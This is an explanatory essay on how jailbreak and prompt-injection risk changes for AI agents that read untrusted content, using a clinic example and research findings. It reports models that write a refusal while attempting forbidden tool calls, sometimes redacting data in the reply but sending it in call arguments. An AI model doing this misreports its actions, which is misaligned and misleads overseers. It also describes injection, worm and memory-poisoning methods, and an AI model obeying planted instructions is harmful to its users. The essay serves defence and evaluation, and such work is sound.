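# How jailbreak risk changes when AI models act as agents that read untrusted content

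## From harmful answers to harmful actions

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI language model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers first studied jailbreaks in chatbots, where a successful attack produces text, such as a phishing letter or directions for making a weapon. Companies now also run these models as agents. An agent is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can browse the web, read files and email, and operate other programs for its user. When an agent fails, it may already have sent a message or deleted a file. The attacker may also be someone other than the user, such as a stranger who wrote a web page that takes over the agent while it is doing legitimate work.

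How much of the older knowledge about jailbreaks survives that change depends on some plain mechanics, beginning with what a refusal is.

### Refusal as one possible continuation

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words that the software stores as numbers. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for each token in the answer.

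A model generates refusals through the same process. Developers instil them largely by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on chosen examples. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as pairing harmful requests with refusals. It also explains why models trained this way turn down some harmless questions. They learn to react to cues in the wording, and some of those cues are harmless. After training, the model has a strong tendency to continue certain kinds of text with a refusal, but other continuations keep some probability. An output-level jailbreak gets the model to produce one of those other continuations, and evaluators judge the attack only by the resulting text.

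Repeating a harmful request is sometimes enough to get past a model's refusal. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older model with public weights, 100 times each. They kept the wording the same and left the degree of randomness at a popular program's default. For half of the requests, a second model acting as grader judged at least one answer to be a successful attack. That figure may be too high, because a single grading mistake among a hundred answers could make a request count as a success, and some of the answers were incoherent. Still, the paper's description of the refusals as "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" fits the mechanism.

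A model can also switch between refusing and complying partway through an answer. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that damping a small coding model's internal signal for a refusal opening raised the success rate of attacks from about 10% to 63%. After fine-tuning on harmful data, the model gave a refusal opening a probability between 0.3 and 0.6 on ten requests. In nine of them, it began to refuse and then supplied the harmful content anyway. Ten requests is a small sample, and the fine-tuning had deliberately weakened the model. But *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes refusal and harmful continuation more generally as competing throughout an answer. It attributes the importance of the opening tokens to a model's tendency to stay consistent with what it has already written. It proposes finding the partial answer that most favours harm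 and training the model to recover a refusal from it.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The basic plan is common to agents generally.

1. The software assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
2. The model continues that prompt. Its output is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is structured output that names a function and its arguments.
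3. If the output is a tool call, the software executes it. The model itself touches nothing.
4. The software appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.
5. The loop ends when the model writes a message and calls no further tool.

A step is one model output with its result. A turn is one exchange with the user, and Bolin points out that a single turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. A run is the whole sequence, which many papers call a trajectory.

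Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise the contrast with chat in *Agent MechSuits*. A single-turn model receives an input x and returns one output a. An agent starts from the context c₀ = x. At step t it draws an action aₜ from a distribution that depends on cₜ₋₁, the environment returns an observation oₜ, and the new context is cₜ = (cₜ₋₁, aₜ, oₜ). The single-turn case has no counterpart to oₜ, which comes from outside the model and can affect every later action, at least until the software trims or summarises the context.

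This also makes a single step hard to judge on its own. Luo and colleagues describe an agent that creates an empty script, which is harmless until a later step writes harmful code into it.

An agent's output can also take effect sooner, because its software may execute a tool call as soon as the model writes it, whereas a person has to read a chat answer and decide what to do. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that a provider can filter a harmful sentence, but nobody can "unfilter" an email that has gone out or a bank transfer that has cleared.

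### Why web text and instructions share one stream

When an agent opens a web page, the page's text arrives as a tool result and joins the same sequence of tokens as the user's request. Software can label parts of that sequence. In Codex, for example, every item in the initial prompt has a role, and the roles are ranked from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. These labels indicate to the model whose words should count for more, but they are also just input, and their effect depends on what the model learned in training.

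In an SQL injection, a classic attack on websites, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. Developers solved this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine never interprets the field's contents as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models allow no such fix because they don't separate data from instructions internally, and there is "only ever 'next token'". In the post's example, a recruiter has a model score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that directs the model to approve it, and the model may well do so.

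David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a helper with privileges that an outsider can talk it into using, and expects that developers may never solve the problem the way they eliminated SQL injection. The model's architecture is a persuasive reason to think there is no hard boundary between the two kinds of text, but it doesn't establish how often a well-trained model mistakes one for the other. Measured takeover rates differ a great deal between models.

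### Direct misuse and indirect prompt injection

Two different kinds of attacker can exploit the loop. In direct misuse, the attacker is the user, who asks their own agent to do something harmful that the developer wanted the model to refuse. The victim is usually someone outside the conversation.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in untrusted content and waits for an agent to read them. Untrusted content is anything an agent reads that neither its user nor its developer wrote or vouched for. The user is typically the victim, and the attacker's goal can be anything the user does not want. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which a user defeats the intent of the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an outsider defeats the intent of the user.

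The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when people used it to describe users typing hostile prompts into a chat window themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named indirect prompt injection and gave the first systematic account of it. They classified its possible effects by threat, including data theft, fraud and malware, and built demonstrations. Some ran on mock assistants that used GPT-4 and had search, email, an address book and a simple memory. Others ran on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser.

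In one demonstration, the assistant read a hostile email and forwarded it to the user's contacts, so the text spread like a computer worm. In another, the assistant saved part of the planted text to its memory and was compromised again in a new session. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in a jailbreak, but it followed such text when it came from a web page, because its filter checked only what users typed.

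These demonstrations on early 2023 systems established that the route existed, but they included no success rates, so they don't show how often it works. The attack on a code-completion tool worked much less well inside larger programs.

An injected action can look harmless. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, uses a set of attacker goals in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025). They range from a ransom scheme that steals and deletes the user's files to an innocuous email to an untrusted recipient. Both count as hijacks, the email only because the user never asked for it.

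A filter that looks for harmful text would find none in that email. The action is wrong because the user doesn't want it, which the wording may not show. Refusal training has the same problem, since it taught the model to react to signs of harm in a request, and "forward this file" has none. Filters on incoming content can look for phrases that attackers commonly use, but David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

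Li and colleagues argue that resisting injection and refusing harmful requests are separate skills. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks: one of harmful user requests, two of injection, and one in which the task itself gives the agent an incentive to break rules. The four resulting rankings of the models showed no detectable agreement (Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for perfect, was 0.10). This result is only suggestive, because the benchmarks also differ in how they score and in what tools they give the agent, and either difference could change the rankings.

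### One request in four settings

Suppose somebody is after one patient's private medical records.

In the first setting, the user asks an ordinary chatbot that has no connection to any clinic, so at worst it repeats something from its training data or advises them on where to look.

The same model could also work in a clinic's office as an agent that can search the patient database and send email. A malicious employee could then tell it to pull a former partner's file and email it to a private account.

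On another day, an honest employee asks the agent to compare the claim rules of two insurers. One of the pages it opens contains instructions, hidden from human visitors, for AI agents to look up a patient's file and mail it to an outside address. These instructions enter the agent's context alongside the employee's question.

In the last setting, the malicious employee asks again, but the developer has switched on a forced tool call, which requires the model to answer with a tool call instead of free text. Developers often do this for routine reasons, such as when another program needs its data in a fixed format.

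| Setting | Who attacks | What counts as failure | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The user | The answer discloses the records or helps the user get them | The provider can block the answer before the user sees it, but cannot make the user forget it |
| Agent with a malicious user | The user | The agent retrieves or sends the file, whatever it writes to the user afterwards | Not once the file has left the clinic |
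| Agent with an honest user and a planted page | The author of the page | The agent does something with patient files that the employee did not ask for | Not once the file has left, and the employee may never notice |
| Agent that must answer with a tool call | The user, or whoever controls the setting | The model fills in a call that would fetch or send the file | Yes, until the software executes the call |

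A failure caused by the planted page is hard to detect from its content. Clinics routinely send patient files to outside addresses, so this email might look like any other. The employee may also get a good comparison of the two insurers, so the answer might not reveal the failure either.

Forcing a tool call causes a problem at step 2 of the loop, where the model can normally choose between writing a message and calling a tool. The model would usually refuse in a message, and the setting removes that option. It could still avoid complying by picking a harmless function or leaving the arguments empty.

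In all three agent settings, a tool call is only text until the software runs it, so an ordinary program could first inspect the call and stop it.

### How researchers count successful attacks

The standard measure is the attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that jailbreak studies usually report the share of *goals* the attacker reaches, rather than the share of attacks that work, as the name suggests. A researcher takes n harmful requests, allows up to K attempts at each, and has a judge (a person, a list of keywords or another model) mark each answer as a success or failure. The rate is the number of requests with at least one success, divided by n.

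The number of attempts, K, strongly affects the risk. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, ninety attempts raise this chance to about 60%, even though the attack itself has not improved. Real attempts are rarely independent and some requests are harder than others, but more attempts still make a success more likely.

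Chouldechova and colleagues found this flaw in a published comparison where one jailbreak method scored 89% and a rival scored 31%. The higher-scoring method had 392 answers per request to choose from, while the rival had one. The team also took another study's harmful requests and sent each to Llama 2 7B Chat fifty times, with no jailbreak and a high randomness setting. This reached a success rate of 83%. The best of that study's seventeen jailbreaks had scored 88% on the same model, with a somewhat different judge.

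The choice of judge can affect the measured success rate just as much. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks that translate a request into a less common language succeeded 96.0% of the time when scored by a keyword check, but 2.7% when scored by a model that graded how specific and convincing the answers were. The keyword check counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For one target model, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

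Even a decent judge can produce misleading success rates. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system.

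CAISI tested agents in AgentDojo, a public test suite with simulated email, banking, travel and chat tools. The user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the material it reads contains an attack that pushes a second task. If the agent completes the second task, the test counts a hijack. Software can often check this directly, for example by looking at whether an email was sent, which removes some of the uncertainty about whether a judge scored the run correctly. Benchmarks still differ in what they count as failure. Li and colleagues distinguish those that check whether the agent took one forbidden action from those that check whether the complete run ended in harm. An agent that starts the attacker's task but botches it can fail the first kind of test and pass the second.

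CAISI measured an average success rate of 57% across five attacker goals, which rose to 80% when it tried each attack 25 times. These averages give equal weight to every goal, from an innocuous email to a ransom scheme, so they don't reflect how much harm each would cause.

The last distinction is between static attacks, which are fixed in advance and often taken from a public collection, and adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's defences. CAISI tested a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known attacks fairly well, with the strongest succeeding on 11% of tasks. Testers then developed attacks for that particular model and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best of these succeeded on 81%. The model is old, so the figures are weak evidence about current agents, but the gap between 11% and 81% comes from the method of testing.

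Nasr and colleagues found a similar gap across 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against injection. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks got past most of them more than 90% of the time. These results show what a determined adversary can achieve, since the team assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, access to the model's internals. Whoever wrote a random web page is likely to have less. Even so, a low success rate for static attacks is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because it only sets a lower bound on an agent's vulnerability.

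## Three views of what changes

People who build agents and people who try to break them can draw opposite conclusions from the same attack success rate. Suppose a browser agent resists 99 of every 100 injection attempts. Many people at AI companies would count that as good progress on a problem they expect to work on for years. Many security engineers would point out that an attacker can try a few hundred times. Researchers who build safety tests for agents might ask whether the testers checked the agent's actions or only its final answer, since an agent can do something harmful partway through a run and still end with a reassuring answer.

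These reactions reflect three views of how agents change the risk. Few people hold only one of them, and OpenAI has published good arguments for two, but the views lead to different choices about where to focus effort and what an agent may do by default.

### A weakness that developers can train down

The most common view in AI laboratories is that prompt injection is a robustness failure, much like a jailbreak. On this view, a model that follows planted instructions has responded wrongly to an unusual input. Developers can find such inputs, train the model to handle them, monitor for attacks that still get through, and repeat. They expect the rate of successful attacks to stay above zero but fall far enough for people to live with it, as they live with spam and card fraud.

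OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) is probably the clearest statement of this position. Published that December with a security update for Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, it concedes that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The same sentence likens injection to scams and social engineering, which helps explain how OpenAI could concede this and keep offering the agent, since people bank and shop online even though scams persist. OpenAI hopes to make attacks "increasingly difficult and costly", and wants users to trust the agent as they would a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", though even competent colleagues occasionally fall for phishing emails. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* goes further and defines injection as a type of social engineering, in which a third party misleads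 the model.

Attackers can study a defence and adapt to it, as Nasr and colleagues did with 12 published defences. OpenAI argues that the developer can find such attacks first, because it has access to the model's internals, knows its own defences and can use a lot of computing power for the search. It trained a model to find injections and let this automated attacker read the target's reasoning, which outsiders can't see. When the attacker finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent against it and sends the new version to every user.

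The search found strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed and that had not appeared in outside reports. That counts in its favour, but it also shows that earlier testing was incomplete, and nobody knows how many strategies remain. The approach works to the extent that OpenAI's attacker finds the same strategies outside attackers would, but sooner.

Anthropic took a similar position when it announced Claude Opus 4.5, a model it has since replaced. It trains its models on web content with planted instructions, scans incoming text for attacks and employs experts to attack the resulting system. Anthropic reported large improvements but called injection "far from a solved problem" and said that even a 1% attack success rate "still represents meaningful risk". It aims for agents to do high-value work "without significant prompt injection risk", which again is not a goal of zero risk.

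By the summer of 2026, reported attack success rates were even lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cited Anthropic's result that no attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with the product's extra safeguards switched on.

People at the laboratories also argue that an imperfect automated check may be safer than relying on an inattentive person to approve an agent's actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user to approve risky actions by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, people caught a planted dangerous command 13.6% of the time, while a machine-learning classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

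The study measured dangerous commands whatever their cause, so it provides little evidence about injection specifically. The testers also were not risking their own files, which may have made them less careful. But the basic point about human approval is hard to dispute. Anthropic doesn't present the check as complete protection and still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

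The comparison with fraud is weaker in two ways. Banks can live with card fraud partly because they can cap losses, reverse payments and refund customers, but no one can reverse the leak of a patient's file. Scammers also have to fool people one at a time, whereas every copy of a model has the same weights, so text that takes over one agent has a good chance of taking over others. Shared weights also help the defender, because one update can fix every copy. It isn't obvious which effect is larger. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* treated the concession as a reason to doubt the whole vision of AI agents.

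The comparison to a jailbreak also needs a qualification. If refusing harmful requests and resisting injection are separate skills, as Li and colleagues argue, training a model to refuse won't also teach it to resist injection. Developers could still use their method to train both, but they can't assume that progress on one means progress on the other.

### A model that cannot be the security boundary

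Security engineers tend to start instead by asking which part of the system enforces the rules. They call this part a security boundary. For instance, a bank's web server checks that a customer owns an account before it shows the balance, and nothing the customer types can make it skip this check.

David C writes in the post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) that language models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" inside a prompt, and that training them to favour their instructions doesn't create one. David C also warns that injection "may never be totally mitigated", and OpenAI said something similar two weeks later. But the NCSC advises designing each system on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model.

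This opinion is common in the profession. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software weaknesses, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. At a security conference in June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI architecture, according to Poireault (2026) in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

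#### The confused deputy

The NCSC's phrase "inherently confusable deputy" builds on the older idea of a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from a nearly true story in Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*.

Norm Hardy had worked at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler that could save debugging notes to any file the user named. The compiler also had permission to write in its own system directory, so that it could record usage statistics. Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. One day a user told the compiler to save the debugging notes to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

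The compiler had permission to change that file even though the user didn't. Hardy traces the problem to the compiler having authority from both the user and Tymshare, and observes that it "has no way to keep them apart". The code that wrote the notes was originally correct, but became dangerous when someone later gave the compiler an extra permission.

Tymshare's engineers could have made the compiler reject the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some requests to write to that directory might be legitimate. Hardy writes that each new exception either created a security hole or broke a working program. The rule for when a program could open a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

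His solution was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. The user would have no capability for the billing file, and so could not give the compiler one.

The clinic's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It can open patient files and send email because the employee can. It also reads a web page whose author has no rights at the clinic. If it follows instructions on the page and sends a file, it has used the employee's authority for the page's author.

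David C thinks the agent's case is worse, hence the word "inherently". Hardy's compiler did two separate jobs, and a programmer could find the code for each and attach the right authority to it. A language model has no separate code for instructions from the employee and instructions from the web page. Both affect the next token through the same calculation.

David C reasons that designers therefore have to assume that an attacker who can fool the model could do as much damage as one with direct access to its tools. Where an organisation can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

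The NCSC post also includes a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model reads something from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. In the clinic, an agent that had opened an insurer's web page could no longer access the patient database. That would defeat the planted instructions however persuasive they were. It would also prevent the agent from checking a particular patient's claim against the insurer's rules, a job the clinic would want done.

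David C considers the problem urgent because of what happened with SQL injection. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had already become a core part of many websites, and safe defaults became normal only after years of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and he expects a similar wave of breaches if they don't plan for prompt injection.

#### Willison's three-part combination

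Willison (2025), who is usually credited with coining the term "prompt injection", gives users a simpler test in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He warns against any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An attacker who writes the untrusted content can get such an agent to collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

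This kind of data theft fails if the agent has no access to private data, reads no untrusted content, or has no outgoing channel. Without private data, the agent has nothing worth stealing. The attacker needs untrusted content to get instructions to the agent and an outgoing channel to get the data out.

Users can assemble the combination without noticing. An email tool gives the agent access to private messages, and anyone who knows the address can add untrusted content to them. It is also hard to identify every outgoing channel, because data can leave in a request for a web page or image, or in a link that the user later clicks. Willison is especially worried about the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting tools to models, because it encourages people to mix tools from different suppliers. No supplier controls which tools are used together, even if each has secured its own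 product.

Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such attacks, and says the vendors promptly fixed nearly all of them, usually by closing the outgoing channel. So when vendors needed a quick repair, they mostly changed what the software around the model could do.

The test covers data theft but leaves out some other harms. An agent with no outgoing channel could still delete its user's files. In one of OpenAI's own tests, a planted email made the Atlas agent send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive, which involved no data theft.

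Willison and the laboratories disagree mostly about how much a low failure rate is worth. He is suspicious of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, and calls 95% "very much a failing grade" in web security. Willison (2026), a running collection of posts, extends the objection to 99%, because an adversary will find whichever 1% still works. A machine part with a 1% failure rate fails more or less at random, but an attacker can search for a failure and then use it repeatedly.

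OpenAI could reply that searching for a working attack costs money, and that few people will spend a lot to rob an ordinary user. That seems right for ordinary users, but it is less reassuring for the clinic and not at all reassuring for a government office. So the two sides would do better to argue about how much it costs to find a working attack than about the average success rate, but researchers report that cost much less often.

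The recent test results have not changed Willison's mind. In August 2026, after Anthropic published the case for auto mode, he wrote that he would love to believe it had solved the problem for Claude Code users but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) agreed with the security researcher Johann Rehberger that the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker is in a sandbox, an environment with limited access to files and the network.

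The security engineers' argument is very strong as a claim about guarantees. A parameterised query prevents input from being run as commands by design, and no number of failed attacks on a model can establish that it has the same protection. The argument is much weaker as a forecast, because it doesn't show that attackers will always be able to find a working injection with little effort.

### The whole run as the unit of risk

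Many researchers who build safety tests for agents have a more basic complaint, that people often score the wrong thing. Grading answers one by one makes sense for a chatbot because its answers are its only behaviour, but an agent's final message may be a poor guide to what the agent did.

An agent's reply alone may not show what it did, and noting only that it called a tool leaves out the reasoning that led to the call and the effect on the system. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents on working software, therefore records a run as an ordered sequence of user requests, tool calls, tool results and replies. It also records evidence from the computer, including changed files and network traffic. *AgentDoG* (2026), which trains models to diagnose unsafe runs, likewise warns that checking only the last turn can miss an earlier harmful action.

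Complete records are especially useful when no single step in a harmful run is obviously harmful. Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentHazard* that harm can come from a sequence of "individually plausible steps". For example, clinic staff routinely look up patient files, summarize them and email insurers. An agent could leak a file by doing these things in a row, and a reviewer who saw only one of the steps would have no reason to object.

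Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, call agent safety over several turns a "trajectory-level, action-grounded problem". Evidence of danger may be scattered across earlier requests, tool results and changes to files, so judging the next action requires considering all of them. But according to *TRACE* (2026), the warning signs in a long run can be sparse, appear late, or get lost among pages of harmless material, so a monitor that reads everything may still overlook them.

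Feng and colleagues also found that the same model failed at noticeably different rates in different agent software. They attribute this to factors such as the developer's instructions, the permissions and how the software routes tool calls. If they are right, a model has no single level of safety, and a good refusal score for the model doesn't show that an agent built from it is safe.

Lin, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement*, think that even judging a complete run is not enough. Testers commonly run an agent once on each task, often with randomness turned off so that it always picks the most probable token. Companies then deploy the same agent with randomness on, so users are exposed to every run it could produce, when testers saw only one. Refusal training makes harmful continuations unlikely but doesn't remove them, so testers are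 unlikely to see the harmful runs they most need to find.

Lin and colleagues propose to search through the possible runs and compute a safety score:

S = (total probability of the runs judged safe) / (total probability of all runs considered)

The search leaves out runs below a chosen likelihood, since it could never cover them all. An S of 1 means that every run it covered was safe. An agent that refuses on its most likely path but complies on several slightly less likely ones gets a lower score, although an ordinary test might pass it too. The calculation assumes that the same tool call always returns the same result, which is reasonable in a test environment but less so on the open web. Like every other measure of this kind, the score also depends on the judge.

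*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends step-by-step scores for finding bugs and for rules that must hold at every moment, such as never sending out a password. For deciding whether to release an agent in a high-risk field, it recommends measures of the whole run instead, because there "the unit of harm is typically an episode", such as a completed workflow or a clinical recommendation.

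The evidence for this view has a selection bias. Feng and colleagues wrote tasks in which each step would look legitimate but the combination would be harmful, then filtered out candidates that didn't fit. Their results show that agents can fail in this way, but not how common such failures are in ordinary use or what share of real attacks need more than one suspicious step.

Much of this work also concerns direct misuse. Dai and colleagues, for example, assume that the attacker is the user, who spreads a harmful goal over several requests. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) converted single harmful requests into such sequences and report that attack success rates rose by 16% on average. An attacker who plants a web page may not need a sequence, because getting the agent to forward one file can be enough. A reviewer still needs the whole run in that case, because they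 have to know what the user asked for to tell that the email forwarding the file was unwanted.

### Where the views are compatible

The whole-run view is mainly about measurement, so it is compatible with either of the others. A laboratory can train a monitor on complete runs, and a security engineer can search the same records for an intruder.

The views of the laboratories and the security engineers have also moved closer together than their slogans suggest. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares prompt injection to social engineering and gives advice similar to the NCSC's. OpenAI reports that the most effective real attacks now look less like crude commands and more like plausible work emails. Filtering them out is roughly the same problem as detecting lies, and the filter often lacks the context it needs. OpenAI concludes that developers should also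 limit the damage an attacker can do after fooling the model.

Its example is a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The company trains the worker and sets rules, but it expects some customers to fool the worker anyway, so its software limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI applies the same reasoning to ChatGPT. Most of the attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses. When an attack fools the model, a separate check looks for attempts to send information from the conversation to a third party and either blocks them or asks the user.

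OpenAI says an attack needs a "source", through which the attacker can influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. This is close to Willison's combination but somewhat broader, since deleting files could also be a sink. The NCSC also recommends techniques that make a model harder to fool, but it warns against products that claim to stop injection altogether.

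Both sides expect some attacks to succeed, and both want several layers of defence. They disagree about which layer should be the main protection for ordinary users by default. In June 2026 OpenAI began offering many users an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's outgoing requests. Willison welcomed it, but inferred that the normal settings don't protect people robustly against a determined data thief. OpenAI's head of security replied that the mode was "not meant for everyone", because it makes ChatGPT somewhat less useful.

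They also disagree about whether one model can guard another. Anthropic's auto mode, which it has been making the default in most of its apps since late October 2026, puts a classifier between the agent and its actions. The classifier is separate from the agent, so an attacker has to get past both. Willison prefers restrictions like Lockdown Mode because no AI system evaluates them, whereas a sufficiently devious text might also fool a guard model. By his standard, a classifier makes attacks harder but is not a security boundary.

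The whole-run researchers criticise both sides. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) argues that defences which inspect one input or one action at a time have limited effect when harm comes from a "composition of individually permissible steps". A classifier or a fixed rule can approve every step of a leak. But some rules avoid this problem without analysing the whole run. For example, the clinic's software could block all outgoing patient data once the agent has opened an outside web page. It would only have to record that the page was opened, however many innocent-looking steps came in between.

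### The factual questions that divide them

Some of what remains is a matter of how much risk people will accept. The rest depends on facts that researchers can test:

1. Does a refusal in chat carry over to tool calls? If it does, the laboratories can build on years of refusal training, and older test results still tell buyers something about agents. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a survey of 210 safety benchmarks in which the great majority scored only text, and none scored a refusal and the accompanying tool calls together. Those benchmarks can't settle the matter.

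2. What happens when a developer forces a tool call? A large rise in harmful calls would suggest that some refusals depend on the model having room to write one. It would also support the argument of Feng and colleagues that safety belongs to the whole agent and its settings.

3. How often do instructions in web pages and files take over an agent? The laboratories need this rate to be low against attackers who adapt. Security engineers need much less for their case, only that a motivated person can find a working attack at a reasonable price.

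4. Can training teach a model to ignore instructions in what it reads? The laboratories' position depends on this more than on anything else, and particularly on whether the training holds up against kinds of attack that it didn't include.

5. Do small failure rates add up over a long run? If each step carries its own small and separate risk, a score for single steps makes a long task look much safer than it is. There is some evidence pointing the other way. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that ordinary earlier work in a session made agents safer when a harmful request arrived, so the risk may not be the same at every step.

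6. Can limits outside the model stop attacks and leave the agent useful? The security engineers' advice is only practical if they can. An agent that may not combine a patient's file with an insurer's web page is safe from one attack and unable to do a good part of its job.

7. What have attackers done outside the laboratory? The comparison with fraud is a claim about real losses, so it needs evidence from real victims. Willison predicted a disaster on the scale of the *Challenger* explosion for coding agents in 2026, and said in August that he would dearly like to be proved wrong by the end of the year.

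## Does a refusal in chat carry over to tool calls?

Suppose someone asks the clinic's model in an ordinary chat to help them get a former partner's medical file, and it refuses. They then ask the same model while it is running as an agent with access to the patient database. It might refuse again without fetching the file, or it might fetch the file and hand it over. It might also fetch the file and then write that it can't share private records, which would look like a refusal to anyone who read only the reply.

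### Refusing in words and acting anyway

*Mind the GAP* counts runs of that last kind. The benchmark places a model in one of six regulated fields (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure) and gives it four or five mock tools. A user then asks for data that the model should not hand over, usually with a known jailbreak technique. The researchers tested six models that were current in February 2026 and collected 17,420 usable data points. Of these, 13,533 came from harmful requests, and the rest came from legitimate requests used as a control.

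Software gave each run two separate scores. The reply passes if it contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the tools. The actions pass if the model attempted no forbidden tool call. A run counts towards the GAP rate when the reply passes and the actions fail:

GAP = (refusal in the final text, with no planted data) AND (at least one forbidden call attempted)

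The GAP rate indicates how far people can trust a model's written refusals. A low rate doesn't mean that the model is safe, because a model that openly complied with every request would have a rate of zero.

The researchers also varied the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions at the start of the context. The neutral version told the model to use its tools to help the user. The safety-reinforced version also told it to check that each action was authorised, and to explain a refusal instead of calling tools. The tool-encouraging version told it to call tools proactively. Even with the safety-reinforced prompt, there were 219 GAP cases, about 5% of the runs with harmful requests, and every model had some. The model attempted one forbidden call in 167 cases and two in the other 52.

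The share of refusals that came with an attempted forbidden call is more informative for anyone who monitors an agent by reading its replies. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 wrote an acceptable refusal in 266 runs and had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. The figure was 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. With the safety-reinforced prompt, the range fell to between 1% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

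Even so, the models more often attempted a forbidden call without refusing cleanly afterwards. The next table shows the share of harmful requests on which each model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced | Tool-encouraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
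| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The wording of the system prompt changed these shares by anywhere from 21 percentage points (Claude) to 57 (GPT-5.2). If a company tested GPT-5.2 with the cautious prompt and then deployed it with the eager one, the agent would behave very differently than it did in testing.

*Mind the GAP* suggests that models write text and choose tools through partly separate internal processes. Human raters mostly graded text during safety training, so the training may have shaped the writing more than the choice of tools. This idea fits well with some GPT-5.2 runs, in which the model replaced sensitive values with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but included the real values in the arguments of its tool calls.

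But the system prompt's effect is evidence against a deep separation. A few cautionary sentences led all six models to attempt fewer forbidden calls, so written warnings do affect whatever process chooses the tools. The paper presents its explanation as a hypothesis, and behavioural tests alone can't confirm it.

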